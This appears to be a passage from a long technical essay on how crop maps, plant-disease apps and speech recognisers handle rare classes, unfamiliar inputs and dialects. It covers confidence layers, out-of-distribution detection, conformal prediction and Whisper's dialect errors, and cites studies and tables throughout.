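Places inside the area with few similar training points had larger errors than cross-validation suggested, so the count would help with an underrepresented crop. If surveyors had labelled only one fonio field, and its signal was distinctive, the index would class similar fields as familiar, but the count would show that their predictions relied on one example. The count would not help where fonio resembles millet. A fonio field there might have dozens of similar training points, all of them millet, and the high count would wrongly suggest that the prediction was reliable.

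There is less evidence from real data. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelking* (2026) supports the basic idea with an example in which cross-validation estimated a map's true accuracy more closely once the researchers limited the map to the area of applicability. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) applied the index to satellite-based estimates of trade at United States ports. Across 60 random splits of the data, the rank correlation between the index and the error averaged 0.25, where 1 would mean that a higher index always came with a larger error. The correlation was positive in 56 splits, so the relationship is probably real, but it is too weak to tell us much about the error at any one port. Meyer and Pebesma expected a weaker relationship where the predictors explain less of the outcome, and crops on small mixed fields are probably such a case.

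For newer crop maps, it is also unclear what distance should be measured in, because many no longer use rainfall or greenness directly. Instead, a large model condenses a year of satellite data for each pixel into an embedding, a list of perhaps 64 or 128 numbers, and a simpler model uses the embedding to assign the crop. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the area of applicability to two such sets of embeddings and notes that rescaling the features changes which of them dominate the distance. Two teams that scale the features differently could therefore draw different areas for the same crop map. Schumacher and colleagues' count similarly depends on how each model weights its predictors, so *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) recommends it mainly as an additional diagnostic.

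### Confidence layers in WorldCereal

WorldCereal, funded by the European Space Agency, has produced global maps for 2021 of temporary crops, maize, cereals as a group, and irrigation. Each map comes with a confidence layer, a second map showing the model's confidence. Digital Earth Africa distributes the maize maps with their confidence layers and recommends them for early warning, drought risk assessment and food security analysis. Another project, Fields of the World, publishes the probability of each class for every pixel in its global map of field boundaries, so users can set their own thresholds.

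WorldCereal's training collection holds about 75 million samples. To reduce regional imbalance, Van Tricht and colleagues used only some of the samples from the European Union and the United States. Labels for land cover were well spread around the world, but those for crop types had large regional gaps. In a global test, 88.5% of the land mapped as temporary crops was mapped correctly, and the map included 92.1% of all temporary cropland. The mapped crop types matched labels from street photographs 82.5% of the time.

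A global average like this could hide poor results in Africa, just as the overall figure hid poor results for rare buildings in the hypothetical survey. CEOS, the international Committee on Earth Observation Satellites, warns users that accuracy may vary between locations and depends especially on the amount and quality of local reference data. It offers the confidence layers as a way to see where the model is less confident. It is unclear whether low confidence coincides with errors on African farms, and a search found no published test. Like the area of applicability, a confidence layer can miss an unfamiliar crop that looks like maize, because the model may give that crop a high maize score.

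In its second phase, WorldCereal offers ready-made models for eleven crop types, and its developers intend to let users train models for any other crop by adding their own labels. A local agency that wants to map fonio would still have to survey fonio fields first.

### Groundnut and millet in Senegal

In a January 2026 study, Lisaius and colleagues tested how well crop models carry over from one year to another. They compared two sets of embeddings, TESSERA and Google DeepMind's AlphaEarth, with seasonal statistics and with the raw satellite series. The table gives accuracy in percent. Its last column shows the share of fields that were millet, roughly the accuracy of a model that always predicts millet.

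| Training year | Test year | TESSERA | AlphaEarth | Seasonal statistics | Raw series | Always "millet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2018 | 85 | 78 | 76 | 79 | 41 |
| 2019 | 2018 | 56 | 45 | 19 | 21 | 41 |
| 2019 | 2019 | 69 | 58 | 62 | 65 | 53 |
| 2018 | 2019 | 63 | 36 | 17 | 16 | 53 |
| 2021 | 2021 | 57 | 49 | 50 | 52 | 42 |

TESSERA did best throughout. When Lisaius and colleagues trained on data from 2018 and tested on data from 2019, it was the only method that beat answering "millet" every time, and by only about 10 percentage points. Recognising farmland was much easier than recognising the crop. A model trained with TESSERA on the 2018 data distinguished cropland, water, bare soil and other land cover in 2019 with an accuracy of 96%.

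Changes in the weather or in farming may explain part of the drop between years, but the labels also changed. Surveyors recorded a second crop in 78% of groundnut fields in 2018, in none in 2019 and in 11% in 2021. Farming is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the survey method probably did. Lisaius and colleagues conclude that the labels for 2019 and 2021 are of lower quality. Some apparent errors may therefore come from wrong or incomplete labels.

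Accuracy also understates the weakness on minor crops. In 2019, TESSERA's accuracy was 69%, but its F1 score averaged only 0.42 when each crop counted equally. Only 14 fields that year were cowpea, so misclassifying all of them would hardly affect the accuracy. In 2021 the researchers merged hibiscus and all crops with fewer than ten labelled fields into "other". A model that labels hibiscus "other" is therefore marked correct, as is a building model that labels an inhabited trullo "Other building".

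The study covers one region, so it doesn't show how well a model trained there would work in Nigeria or Mali. It also doesn't evaluate the models' confidence, although they calculated a probability for every crop in every pixel. Checking whether those probabilities fell when accuracy dropped from 85% to 56% would need no new fieldwork.

### PLANTEUR: coffee and vanilla outside the score

*PLANTEUR* (Wolters, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), a test released in November 2026, mainly examines how models perform when moved to another place. It combines satellite images of six French overseas territories with the crops that farmers declared there in 2019. Models have to assign each pixel to one of seven crop classes, including sugarcane, banana and pineapple, or to "background", meaning land without crops.

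The main score is the mean intersection over union. For each of the eight classes, it divides the area labelled as that class in both the map and the declarations by the area labelled as that class in either, then averages the results. The best model scored 41%, although it labelled 92% of pixels correctly. Most of that accuracy came from background pixels. A map with no crops would get 81% of pixels right and score 10%.

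Wolters and colleagues then left out one territory at a time, trained on the others and tested on the one left out. These are the scores in percent for the model with the best average:

| Territory left out | Best model | All background |
|---|---|---|
| Réunion | 28 | 9 |
| Guadeloupe | 33 | 10 |
| Martinique | 37 | 10 |
| Guyane (French Guiana) | 17 | 10 |
| Mayotte | 12 | 12 |
| Average | 25 | 10 |

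The fall from 41% to 25% overstates the difficulty of moving to a new place. A class that doesn't occur in a territory counts as zero in that territory's average, so even a perfect map of a territory with only four of the seven crops would score 62.5%. In Mayotte, more than 99% of the test pixels are background, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model maps crops. Guyane is better evidence of failure, since the model did only slightly better there than a map without crops.

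Adding many labels from elsewhere can make minor crops harder to learn. Wolters and colleagues gave the models 100 labelled pixels per class from the tropical territories, then added a large collection from mainland France. The score of a model using AlphaEarth embeddings fell from 22% to 14%. Sugarcane, banana, pineapple and tropical tubers don't occur in the mainland collection, so the added labels far outnumbered the few examples of these crops. When the researchers drew equal numbers of pixels per class from both sources, the score returned to 22%.

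PLANTEUR has no class for coffee, cacao, vanilla, maize, potatoes, ylang-ylang (a tree grown for its perfume oil) or several other crops, because Wolters and colleagues marked as "void" every crop with fewer than 40,000 labelled pixels (400 hectares). The void pixels make up only 0.2% of the total and count in neither training nor scoring.

Coffee is absent from the benchmark, so a model's score doesn't change if it labels a coffee plot as banana or background, whether its confidence is 30% or 99%. But anyone who uses the model to map Réunion will get one of the eight labels for every coffee plot.

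Leaving out such small classes is defensible, because a score based on a handful of plots would be very noisy. But researchers could still use the void pixels, of which the test images contain about 27,000, to check whether models are less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on listed crops. Neighbouring pixels often belong to the same plot, so there are far fewer independent examples, but the test would at least reveal extreme overconfidence.

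The declarations also leave out many farms. Only farmers in the European Union's farm subsidy scheme have to report their crops, and Wolters and colleagues point out that many small farms aren't in it. An undeclared coffee plot probably counts as background, so a model that correctly recognises it as farmland would be marked wrong. Sirko and colleagues' building model had the same problem where annotators had missed houses.

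### Harvest estimates and farm aid

In 2020, the government of Togo planned to give farmers COVID-19 aid but lacked a detailed map of their fields. Kerner, Tseng and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Response Crop Maps in Data Sparse Regions*, produced one in under ten days from 1,319 Togolese labels and about 36,000 from around the world. They tested it and several alternatives on randomly chosen points. The last column, recall divided by precision, estimates the mapped area of cropland as a share of the true area.

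| Map | Precision | Recall | Mapped area / true area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus, 100 m pixels | 54% | 24% | 44% |
| GFSAD, 30 m pixels | 62% | 62% | 100% |
| Random forest, Togolese labels only | 66% | 88% | 133% |
| Neural network supplied to the government | 81% | 68% | 84% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Copernicus map, which gives the share of each pixel under crops instead of labelling the whole pixel as cropland or not. The older GFSAD map misses 38% of the cropland, but its total is almost exactly right because it wrongly marks a similar area of other land as cropland. Errors can cancel out in the same way in building counts.

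The network supplied to the government missed 32% of the cropland, while the random forest missed 12% but marked more land as cropland by mistake. For distributing aid, the random forest's errors may have been easier to correct, since false fields, like false houses, are easier to discover than missing ones. Kerner and colleagues could have found more fields by lowering the network's 50% threshold, but they saw no way to build a test set large and varied enough to choose a different threshold for the whole country. They report that the map helped to inform the government's decisions, but they do not report that anyone lost aid because of it.

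This test also leaves out the places that were hardest to judge. Four experts judged 350 points from high-resolution images, and all four agreed on only 52% of them. Kerner and colleagues dropped the 44 points on which the experts were evenly split.

Confusing one crop with another distorts harvest estimates even if the map shows every field. Suppose a district has 8,000 hectares of millet yielding one tonne per hectare and 2,000 hectares of fonio yielding half a tonne per hectare. The harvest is 9,000 tonnes, but a map that shows all the land as millet leads to an estimate of 10,000. The difference is enough grain to feed 5,000 people for a year at 200 kilograms each, and a food agency relying on the estimate might recognise a shortage too late. The same map could also cause a false alarm if the fonio ripens earlier, because some fields mapped as millet would turn brown weeks before the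 rest, which may look like drought on a satellite monitor.

Meyer and Pebesma suggest using the index to decide where to collect more labels, since new training points in unfamiliar environments enlarge the area of applicability. In the earlier example, surveyors would go first to field B, with an index of 2.5, where they might find ordinary millet. They would give low priority to field A, where fonio grows, because its index is only 0.5.

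## Plant photographs: telling a rare species from an unknown one

A farmer who grows fonio might photograph a leaf with brown streaks and send it to a plant-diagnosis app. If the developers never trained the app on fonio, neither the crop nor the disease is on its list, and the app may name a maize disease that causes similar streaks. The farmer could then spend money on a fungicide that does nothing. A useful app would report that the leaf matches no listed crop, but would still name a rare disease of a listed crop, even after training on only a dozen photographs of that disease. Doing both is hard because the signals that reveal an unknown class also tend to flag rare known classes.

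### From laboratory leaves to farm photographs

Early research relied heavily on PlantVillage, a collection of 54,305 photographs of leaves from 14 crops, sorted into 38 classes. PlantVillage's makers removed each leaf from the plant, placed it against a grey or black background and photographed it with a single camera, according to *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (2022). *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection* (2016), by Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé, introduced a network that correctly labelled 99.35% of the test leaves, but only 31.4% of photographs taken under other conditions.

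The gap was still there ten years later. In *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition*, Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues (2026) combined PlantVillage with five other collections from Ghana, Uganda, Tanzania and India. One of these, PlantDoc, has about 2,600 photographs with cluttered backgrounds and uneven light. The table shows F1 scores in percent for a small standard network, with each disease weighted equally.

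| Training photographs | Tested on PlantVillage | Tested on PlantDoc |
|---|---|---|
| PlantVillage | 99 | 11 |
| PlantDoc | 32 | 57 |
| All six collections | 97 | 38 |

The pooled network's training data included photographs from PlantDoc, so the 38% doesn't show that it can handle an unfamiliar place. The network trained on PlantDoc alone did better, though it had fewer diseases to choose from. The pooled network scored between 50% and 59% on the three African collections. A version that identified the crop before the disease scored only 2 to 5 percentage points higher. Even the combined dataset covers just 18 crops, excluding fonio, millet, sorghum and cowpea.

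*TinyCNN* (2026) offers an explanation for the collapse in accuracy on PlantDoc. It highlighted the parts of a picture that most influenced a network's answer. Where accuracy collapsed, the highlighted area had shifted from the leaf to the background. The networks in Jones and colleagues' experiment similarly recognised the water instead of the bird.

Better models have raised the scores on field photographs, but not to laboratory levels. *A100* (2026), a large model trained on agricultural images, reached 99.96% accuracy on PlantVillage's laboratory photographs and 64.89% on PlantDoc's field photographs. In *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026), standard networks classified 59% to 64% of PlantDoc correctly, and adding a language model to arbitrate between two networks raised this to 68.5%. Such results normally come from networks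 trained on some of PlantDoc's photographs, so they aren't comparable with the 11% above. They also cover only listed diseases, so a separate test is needed to find out how a model handles a plant outside the list, such as fonio.

### Why rare classes look unknown

*Plant identification in an open-world (LifeCLEF 2016)* (Goëau, Bonnet and Joly, 2025) describes a contest in which systems had to identify 1,000 species from western Europe and reject photographs of any other species.

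A typical detector gives each photograph a score for unfamiliarity and flags those above a cut-off. Photographs of a common disease score low, but those of a rare one may score high because the network was trained on few examples of it. Similarly, an ordinary millet field in an unusually wet valley can fall outside a crop map's area of applicability.

Suppose an app receives 1,000 photographs, of which 900 show common listed diseases, 50 show rare listed diseases and 50 show unlisted crops.

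| Cut-off | Common diseases flagged | Rare diseases flagged | Unlisted crops flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45 of 900 (5%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| High | 9 of 900 (1%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |

With the low cut-off, most farmers whose plants have a rare disease get no diagnosis, although the right one is on the list. The false-alarm rate across all listed diseases is only 8%, which hides this problem. With the high cut-off, most of these farmers get a diagnosis, but half of the farmers with unlisted crops get a wrong one and no warning.

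In *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how much long-tailed training data, which has a few common classes and many rare ones, harms the detection of unknown pictures. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a long-tailed version in which the most common class had 100 times as many training pictures as the rarest. They set each detector's cut-off so that it caught 95% of unknown pictures, then counted how many familiar ones it also flagged.

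The share of familiar pictures flagged rose from 53% after balanced training to 66% after long-tailed training when the signal was the top option's probability, and from 15% to 35% with a stronger method called outlier exposure. A plot of the network's features suggested a reason, as horses and ships, which were rare in training, overlapped heavily with the unknown pictures, while aeroplanes, cars and birds, which were common, were well separated from them. Standard corrections for uneven classes helped little.

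### Training a network to separate rare from unknown

Wang and colleagues' own method, PASCL, builds on outlier exposure, which trains the network on labelled pictures and a large collection of unrelated ones. For the unrelated pictures, training pushes the network to divide its probability evenly among the classes, such as 10% each for ten classes.

PASCL then adds a penalty that applies only to pictures from rare classes and depends on how similar their features are to those of other pictures. For a rare picture x and another picture p of the same class, the penalty is

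−ln( e^s(x,p) / Σₐ e^s(x,a) ),

where s is the similarity score and the sum runs over all the other rare-class pictures and unrelated pictures in the comparison. If x has several partners from its own class, the penalty is the average over them.

Suppose a picture of a ship has a similarity of 2 to another ship and of 1 and 0 to two unrelated pictures. The fraction is 67%, so the penalty is 0.41. If training lowers the first unrelated picture's similarity from 1 to −1, the fraction rises to 84% and the penalty falls to 0.17. Training therefore draws the ships together and moves them away from the unrelated pictures.

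The penalty excludes common classes because they and the unrelated pictures make up most of the training data. If it included them, the network would mainly learn to tell common classes from unrelated pictures, which it can already do. The penalty also doesn't pull the unrelated pictures towards each other, since they have no subject in common.

In the last stage, Wang and colleagues add a copy of some of the network's layers, including the one that assigns labels. They train this copy on familiar pictures only, correcting for how common each class is. Each new picture then passes through the network twice, once with the original layers to score how unfamiliar it is and once with the copy to label it.

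The table compares outlier exposure alone with the full method on long-tailed versions of three collections. The middle column again uses a cut-off that catches 95% of unknown pictures.

| Collection | Familiar pictures flagged | Accuracy on familiar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.7% → 33.4% | 73.8% → 77.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.9% → 67.4% | 39.0% → 43.1% |
| ImageNet | 88.2% → 87.5% | 37.6% → 45.5% |

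The method improved labelling much more than detection. On ImageNet, a detector that caught 95% of unknown pictures also flagged nearly nine in ten familiar ones as unknown, which would make it useless in an app. The gain depended on the kind of unknown picture. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, false alarms fell from 16% to 12% when the unknown pictures were photographs of house numbers. They stayed at 57% when the unknown pictures came from CIFAR-100, whose everyday objects and animals look more like the familiar classes. A fonio leaf is probably closer to the CIFAR-100 case, because it resembles the leaves of other cereals.

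A recent result on insects is much better. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that an unknown species often resembles one particular known species, which can lead to confident errors. The method uses photographs of additional species to learn a boundary around each known one, instead of treating everything unknown as a single class. On a test with insects from Central America, it reached an average AUROC of 98.4%, where 50% is guessing, and identified 95.2% of the known species correctly. A developer could try the same with leaves, but would need photographs of unlisted crops that resemble the listed ones.

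### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment will fix detectors that rely on a classifier trained only on familiar classes. In their view, neither unusual features nor uncertainty about the label shows how likely a picture is to come from outside those classes.

Bayes' rule shows what is missing:

odds that a photograph is unlisted = (share of unlisted photographs / share of listed ones) × P(photograph | unlisted) / P(photograph | listed).

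Suppose 10% of the photographs sent to an app show crops that are not on its list, and the rest show listed diseases. A leaf with a rare listed disease resembles 1 in 1,000 photographs of listed diseases and 1 in 10,000 photographs of unlisted crops. A fonio leaf also resembles 1 in 1,000 photographs of listed diseases, but it resembles 1 in 20 photographs of unlisted crops. The chance that the photograph shows an unlisted crop is about 1% for the first leaf and 85% for the second. A detector that measures only how unusual each leaf is among listed diseases would give both the same score.

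Li and colleagues also estimated how much better detectors could become. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unknown pictures, an advantage ordinary detectors don't have. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two on the harder collections, so the features lacked some of the necessary information. Keeping only the most useful features improved a distance-based detector by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the features that helped with one set of unknown pictures made detection worse on others.

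Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on pictures altered in ways that didn't change the right answer, such as by adding noise. A photograph of a leaf with a listed disease, taken in poor light, is one example. PASCL builds on outlier exposure and may share this weakness, although its separate layers for labelling might reduce it.

The closest thing to a reply is *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), which describes the work as complementary. In that paper, a detector scored 0.326 on a collection of scanned documents, which is worse than guessing. The test wrongly treated memos as an unknown class, although the model had trained on them. The detector was therefore marked wrong for recognising memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data, the score rose to 0.911.

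Some reported failures may therefore be mistakes in the tests, but such mistakes do not explain the detectors' failures in general. When Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of familiar and unknown collections, the warning sign for this mistake appeared in only one, which was probably just a hard pair. In 19 corrected tests, a classifier that had seen labelled examples of the unknown class separated it from the familiar ones with scores of 0.87 to 1.00. Detectors without such examples still scored lower, which supports Li and colleagues.

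Choosing the most accurate classifier doesn't solve the problem either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 56 versions of the same network with 21 detection methods. As accuracy on familiar classes increased, detection of unknown ones improved at first and then got worse.

Li and colleagues' argument is strongest where nobody can predict what the unknown inputs will be. An app for one region's crops is an easier case, because an agronomist could list most of the other plants that grow there. The success with insects suggests that photographs of those plants would help considerably and would supply some of the information that Bayes' rule requires. But if developers had many good photographs of fonio diseases, they could add fonio to the crops the app covers.

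### Returning several names

An app can also show that an identification is uncertain by returning several possible names. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing which names to include, using labelled photographs kept out of the network's training. For each photograph, the developer calculates 1 minus the probability that the network gave the correct name. With 99 photographs and a target of including the correct name 90% of the time, the cut-off is the 90th smallest of these values. If that value is 0.85, the app returns every name with a probability of at least 15%. For a plant with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 12% and 8%, it returns the first two names.

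The method works because a new photograph from the same source, ranked by value with the other 99, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest values, and when it is, the set contains the right name. This 90% set coverage holds however poor the network is, although a poor network needs larger sets. The guarantee does not apply to farm photographs if the developer chose the cut-off using laboratory photographs. For an unlisted crop, set coverage is zero because no set can contain the right name.

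The 90% is also an average over photographs, so species with more photographs count for more. Suppose 1,000 photographs include 94 of each of 10 common species and one of each of 60 rare species. The app's lists contain the right name for 882 of the 940 photographs of common species (94%) and 18 of the 60 photographs of rare ones (30%). Set coverage is 90% overall, but only 39% when each species counts equally.

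In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) found this pattern in Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of photographs of 1,081 plant species from the identification app Pl@ntNet. They compared three ways of choosing names, all with a target of 90%.

| Method | Average number of names | Species with set coverage of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
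| A separate cut-off for each species | 780 | 0 |
| One cut-off, adjusted for how common each species is | 2.57 | 180 |

With one cut-off, the lists are short enough to check, but for 421 species (39%) they contain the right name no more than half the time. Some of these species may score this low by chance, because many have only a few test photographs. But Ding and colleagues found similar overall results on a smaller set of species with 100 test photographs each.

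Separate cut-offs can guarantee that lists include the correct name at least 90% of the time for every species, but they make the lists too long to be useful. Suppose a species has eight held-out photographs. A new photograph of it has a 1 in 9 chance (11%) of having a higher value than all eight, so even a cut-off at the highest value would miss the species more than 10% of the time. The only way to guarantee 90% is to include the species in every list, whatever the photograph shows. Avoiding this takes at least nine held-out photographs, and most species in the collection probably have fewer.

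The adjusted method divides each name's probability by the species' share of the training photographs. A common species with a probability of 60% and a share of 2% scores 30. A rare species with a probability of 3% and a share of 0.01% scores 300, so it enters the list first. Ding and colleagues prove that, if the probabilities and shares were exact, no other rule with the same average list length could achieve higher set coverage averaged over species. Narasimhan and colleagues' rule for rare classes also adjusts probabilities for how common a group is, but chooses a single label. Adding one name to the average list reduces the number of badly served species by more than half, but 180 remain.

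Ding and colleagues also tried a compromise between the shared and the separate cut-offs. Moving 1% of the way from the separate cut-offs towards the shared one shortened the average list from 780 names to 7.6. This lowers the guaranteed set coverage to 80%, but actual coverage stayed close to 90%. Another version gives extra weight to chosen species. When they applied it to 33 species at risk of extinction, set coverage for those species improved, the lists grew slightly, and coverage for other species did not noticeably fall.

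A longer list helps only a user who can recognise the right name on it. Ding and colleagues simulated an expert who always picks the right name if it is there and a novice who picks at random. A novice with a list of 780 names would be right about once in 780 attempts. Real users fall between these two, and the simulation leaves out the effort of comparing photographs.

Two papers from 2026 continue this work. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* is about guaranteeing the average coverage across classes, and *Predicted Class Correction* deals with classes that have no held-out examples.

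### Diagnosis apps on farms

A limited search found no field evaluation of how often a diagnosis app answered "unknown" and whether that answer was right. The closest is *GranoScan* (Dainelli, Bruno and colleagues, 2024), a study of a free app of the same name that covers more than 80 diseases, pests and weeds of wheat. About 40 Italian farmers helped design the app and asked for a way to handle unknown cases. The app lets users choose "I am not sure" when they don't know what kind of problem they are photographing. It also hides any result with a score below 30% or 40%, depending on the type of problem.

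Dainelli and colleagues checked the app's answers on photographs that users took between March and July 2022. For leaf diseases, accuracy was about 77%, but precision averaged only 57% when each class counted equally. The app recognised three common diseases perfectly but never recognised black rust on leaves, which was rare that year and appeared in only nine photographs, all with early symptoms.

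The cut-offs did not stop all confident errors on unlisted problems. The app sometimes labelled dark spots as brown or black rust when the cause was an unlisted fungus or a lack of nutrients. A farmer who trusted that answer might spray a fungicide on plants that needed fertiliser. The app's accuracy in naming weed species was 60%, partly because some photographs showed unlisted weeds.

In a study of Plantix, a diagnosis app for many crops, a probability threshold excluded most of the farmers' photographs. *Biotic Yield Losses in the Southern Amazon, Brazil* (Hampf, Nendel and colleagues, 2021) reports that the app had precision and recall of about 91% on test images. The team, which included staff of the app's developer, then used farmers' photographs to map diseases in two Brazilian states. After removing ornamental plants and repeated shots, they had 44,926 photographs. They kept only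 the 15,921 (35%) for which the app gave both the crop and the disease a probability above 50%.

The test images came partly from the app's own users, so the difference between laboratory and farm photographs does not fully explain the low share. Nobody labelled the 29,005 excluded photographs, so it is unclear whether they showed rare diseases, unlisted ones or common ones in poor light. If many showed rare diseases, the maps will underestimate how widespread those diseases are. The researchers did not check the remaining diagnoses individually either.

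The 50% threshold applied only to the maps. The app shows farmers the most likely diagnoses in order, with descriptions and reference photographs, and farmers confirm or reject them. They can catch errors this way, but they may be using the app because they can't identify the disease themselves. When Dainelli and colleagues asked their 40 farmers what made problems in wheat hard to recognise, 80% named a lack of knowledge or reference material.

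## Speech recognition and dialect: fluent transcripts without a warning

Someone who reads an automatic transcript often has no recording to check it against, whereas a farmer can compare a diagnosis app's answer with the leaf. A wrong transcript can also read as smoothly as a right one. *Beyond WER* (Liang, Ballier and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Whisper, a speech recogniser OpenAI released in 2022. A Turkish speaker said "Silahlar" ("weapons"), and Whisper wrote "Selamun Aleykum" ("peace be upon you"). That is a common greeting, so only someone who had heard the recording would know it was wrong.

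### From sound to sentences

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). The software cuts a recording into 30-second pieces and turns each into a chart of how strong the sound is at each pitch over time. The network's encoder condenses the chart into features, and its decoder writes the transcript one token at a time. Each token's probability depends on the features and the text so far.

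The decoder is therefore a language model that also receives sound. This helps with mumbled speech, because the surrounding words narrow down what the speaker could have said. But the decoder can also add words that have no basis in the audio. Early versions of Whisper tended to add plausible but almost always incorrect speaker names, because many internet transcripts name the speakers. Radford and colleagues stopped this with extra training on transcripts without names.

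The same mechanism can replace dialect with standard language. Suppose a speaker of African American English says "he a pastor". The sound fits those words three times as well as "he's a pastor", but the standard wording is 20 times as common in the text the model learned from. Combining them gives odds of 20 to 3 for the standard wording, or a probability of 87%, so the model produces a fluent but wrong transcript with high confidence. If the model had learned from many more speakers of the dialect, the sound might favour the correct wording by 40 to 1, which would make the overall odds 2 to 1 in its favour. Whisper combines the same two kinds of evidence, though it doesn't calculate them separately.

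*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) measured such a preference in GPT-2, an older text model, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of reasonable ways to continue a phrase at each word. GPT-2's perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor".

Standardising speech in a transcript is often harmless. In *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025), Whisper wrote "going to" where the human transcript had "gonna". Dialect vocabulary is a bigger problem. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025) reports that Whisper large-v3 correctly transcribed 75% of dialect words that differed from standard German only in pronunciation or word form. When speakers used words specific to the dialect, 63% of the results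 were errors.

### Error rates for dialect speakers

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. Those systems are now out of date, but the study's design is still useful. The researchers compared 2,141 snippets from each group, matched by length and by the speakers' age and gender. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The rate averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and the gap was large for all five systems. It exceeded 50% in 23% of Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of white speakers'.

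The researchers concluded that the systems had probably learned from too few recordings of Black speakers. Word prediction did not seem to be the main cause. Despite phrases like "he a pastor", the Black speakers' words were easier overall for three text models to predict. When the researchers compared short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words, the error rate was still about twice as high for Black speakers. In a model like Whisper, though, the two causes can work together. Unfamiliar pronunciation weakens the evidence from the sound, so the decoder relies more on its word predictions.

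Recording quality may explain part of the gap. Errors were most frequent in Princeville, North Carolina, where interviewers used cassette tape in 2004. The identical phrases came from the same recordings, so they don't rule this out. But the interviews in Washington, DC, were digital, and the median error rate there was still 31%, compared with 15% and 18% at the two Californian sites.

Newer models make fewer errors. Radford and colleagues measured an error rate of 16% for Whisper large-v2 and 36% for an earlier model, wav2vec 2.0, on the collection that supplied the Black speakers' interviews.

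Arabic dialects remain difficult. Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues (2026), in *Almieyar*, recorded speakers of 17 dialects describing pictures of food, festivals and other local subjects. Because the recordings were new, no model could have trained on them. These are the results for four of the 12 systems:

| System | Words wrong | Characters wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 34.9% | 16.5% |
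| Voxtral Mini 4B | 41.1% | 20.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 49.5% | 29.0% |
| Wav2Vec2-53-AR | 79.1% | 29.4% |

Whisper and Wav2Vec2 had nearly the same character error rate, but Wav2Vec2 got far more words wrong. In this test, Wav2Vec2 predicted characters from the sound without a decoder that predicts likely text, so it often produced a visible misspelling of the right word. Whisper's errors were concentrated in fewer words, which suggests that it replaced whole words more often. Its transcripts are more accurate, but their errors may be harder to spot. Ghahroodi and colleagues found standard Arabic words in place of dialect ones, though this was not the most common kind of error.

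The amount of research on a dialect was a poor guide to its error rate. GPT-4o Transcribe did worst on Egyptian Arabic (49.7%), one of the best-documented dialects, and best on a combined group of Iraqi and Ahwazi Arabic (28.3%). Almost no earlier research had covered speech recognition for Ahwazi, a dialect of south-western Iran. The comparison is weak, however, because the paper reports about 50 minutes of speech per dialect and also about 50 minutes per speaker, so some results may depend on very few voices. Many dialects also have no standard spelling, so a word error rate can count an acceptable spelling as a mistake.

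Even a recent model can make many more errors than a newer one. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) compared 15 systems on a small sample of Arabic call-centre recordings. GPT-4o Transcribe had a word error rate of 39%, while the newer GPT-Transcribe had 19%. But changing systems doesn't always help. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a test of dictation software, found that all the systems shared some errors on Saudi and Emirati Arabic. When systems substitute the same wrong word, comparing their transcripts won't reveal the error either.

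Dialect errors also tend to be wrong words rather than gaps in the text. *Summary of the ChinaVoices Challenge 2026* (2026) reports that in a contest on Chinese dialects, 83% to 87% of the three best systems' errors were substitutions of one character for another. The rest were missing or extra characters.

### When a language is not on the list

Whisper assigns speech to one of 99 languages before transcribing it, unless the user has set the language. A language outside the list will always be misidentified, as *Modernizing Open-Set Speech Language Identification* (2022) points out. Radford and colleagues tested Whisper on 102 languages, 20 of which were missing from its training data. It identified the language correctly in 80.3% of cases for the other 82, but in only 64.5% across all 102.

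Once the software chooses a neighbouring language, the decoder produces text in that language. Accents can cause the same mistake even when the right language is on the list. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that Whisper identified Midwestern American speech as English every time, but Malaysian-accented English only 61.4% of the time.

*Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification* (2026) tested MMS, a language identifier that covers about 4,000 languages, on three collections of non-native English. It also measured the probability Whisper gave to each token, shown here as a typical value.

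| Collection | Labelled as English by MMS | Typical token probability in Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Svarah (Indian speakers) | 14% | 17% |
| L2-ARCTIC | 57% | 22% |
| ALLSSTAR | 93% | 36% |

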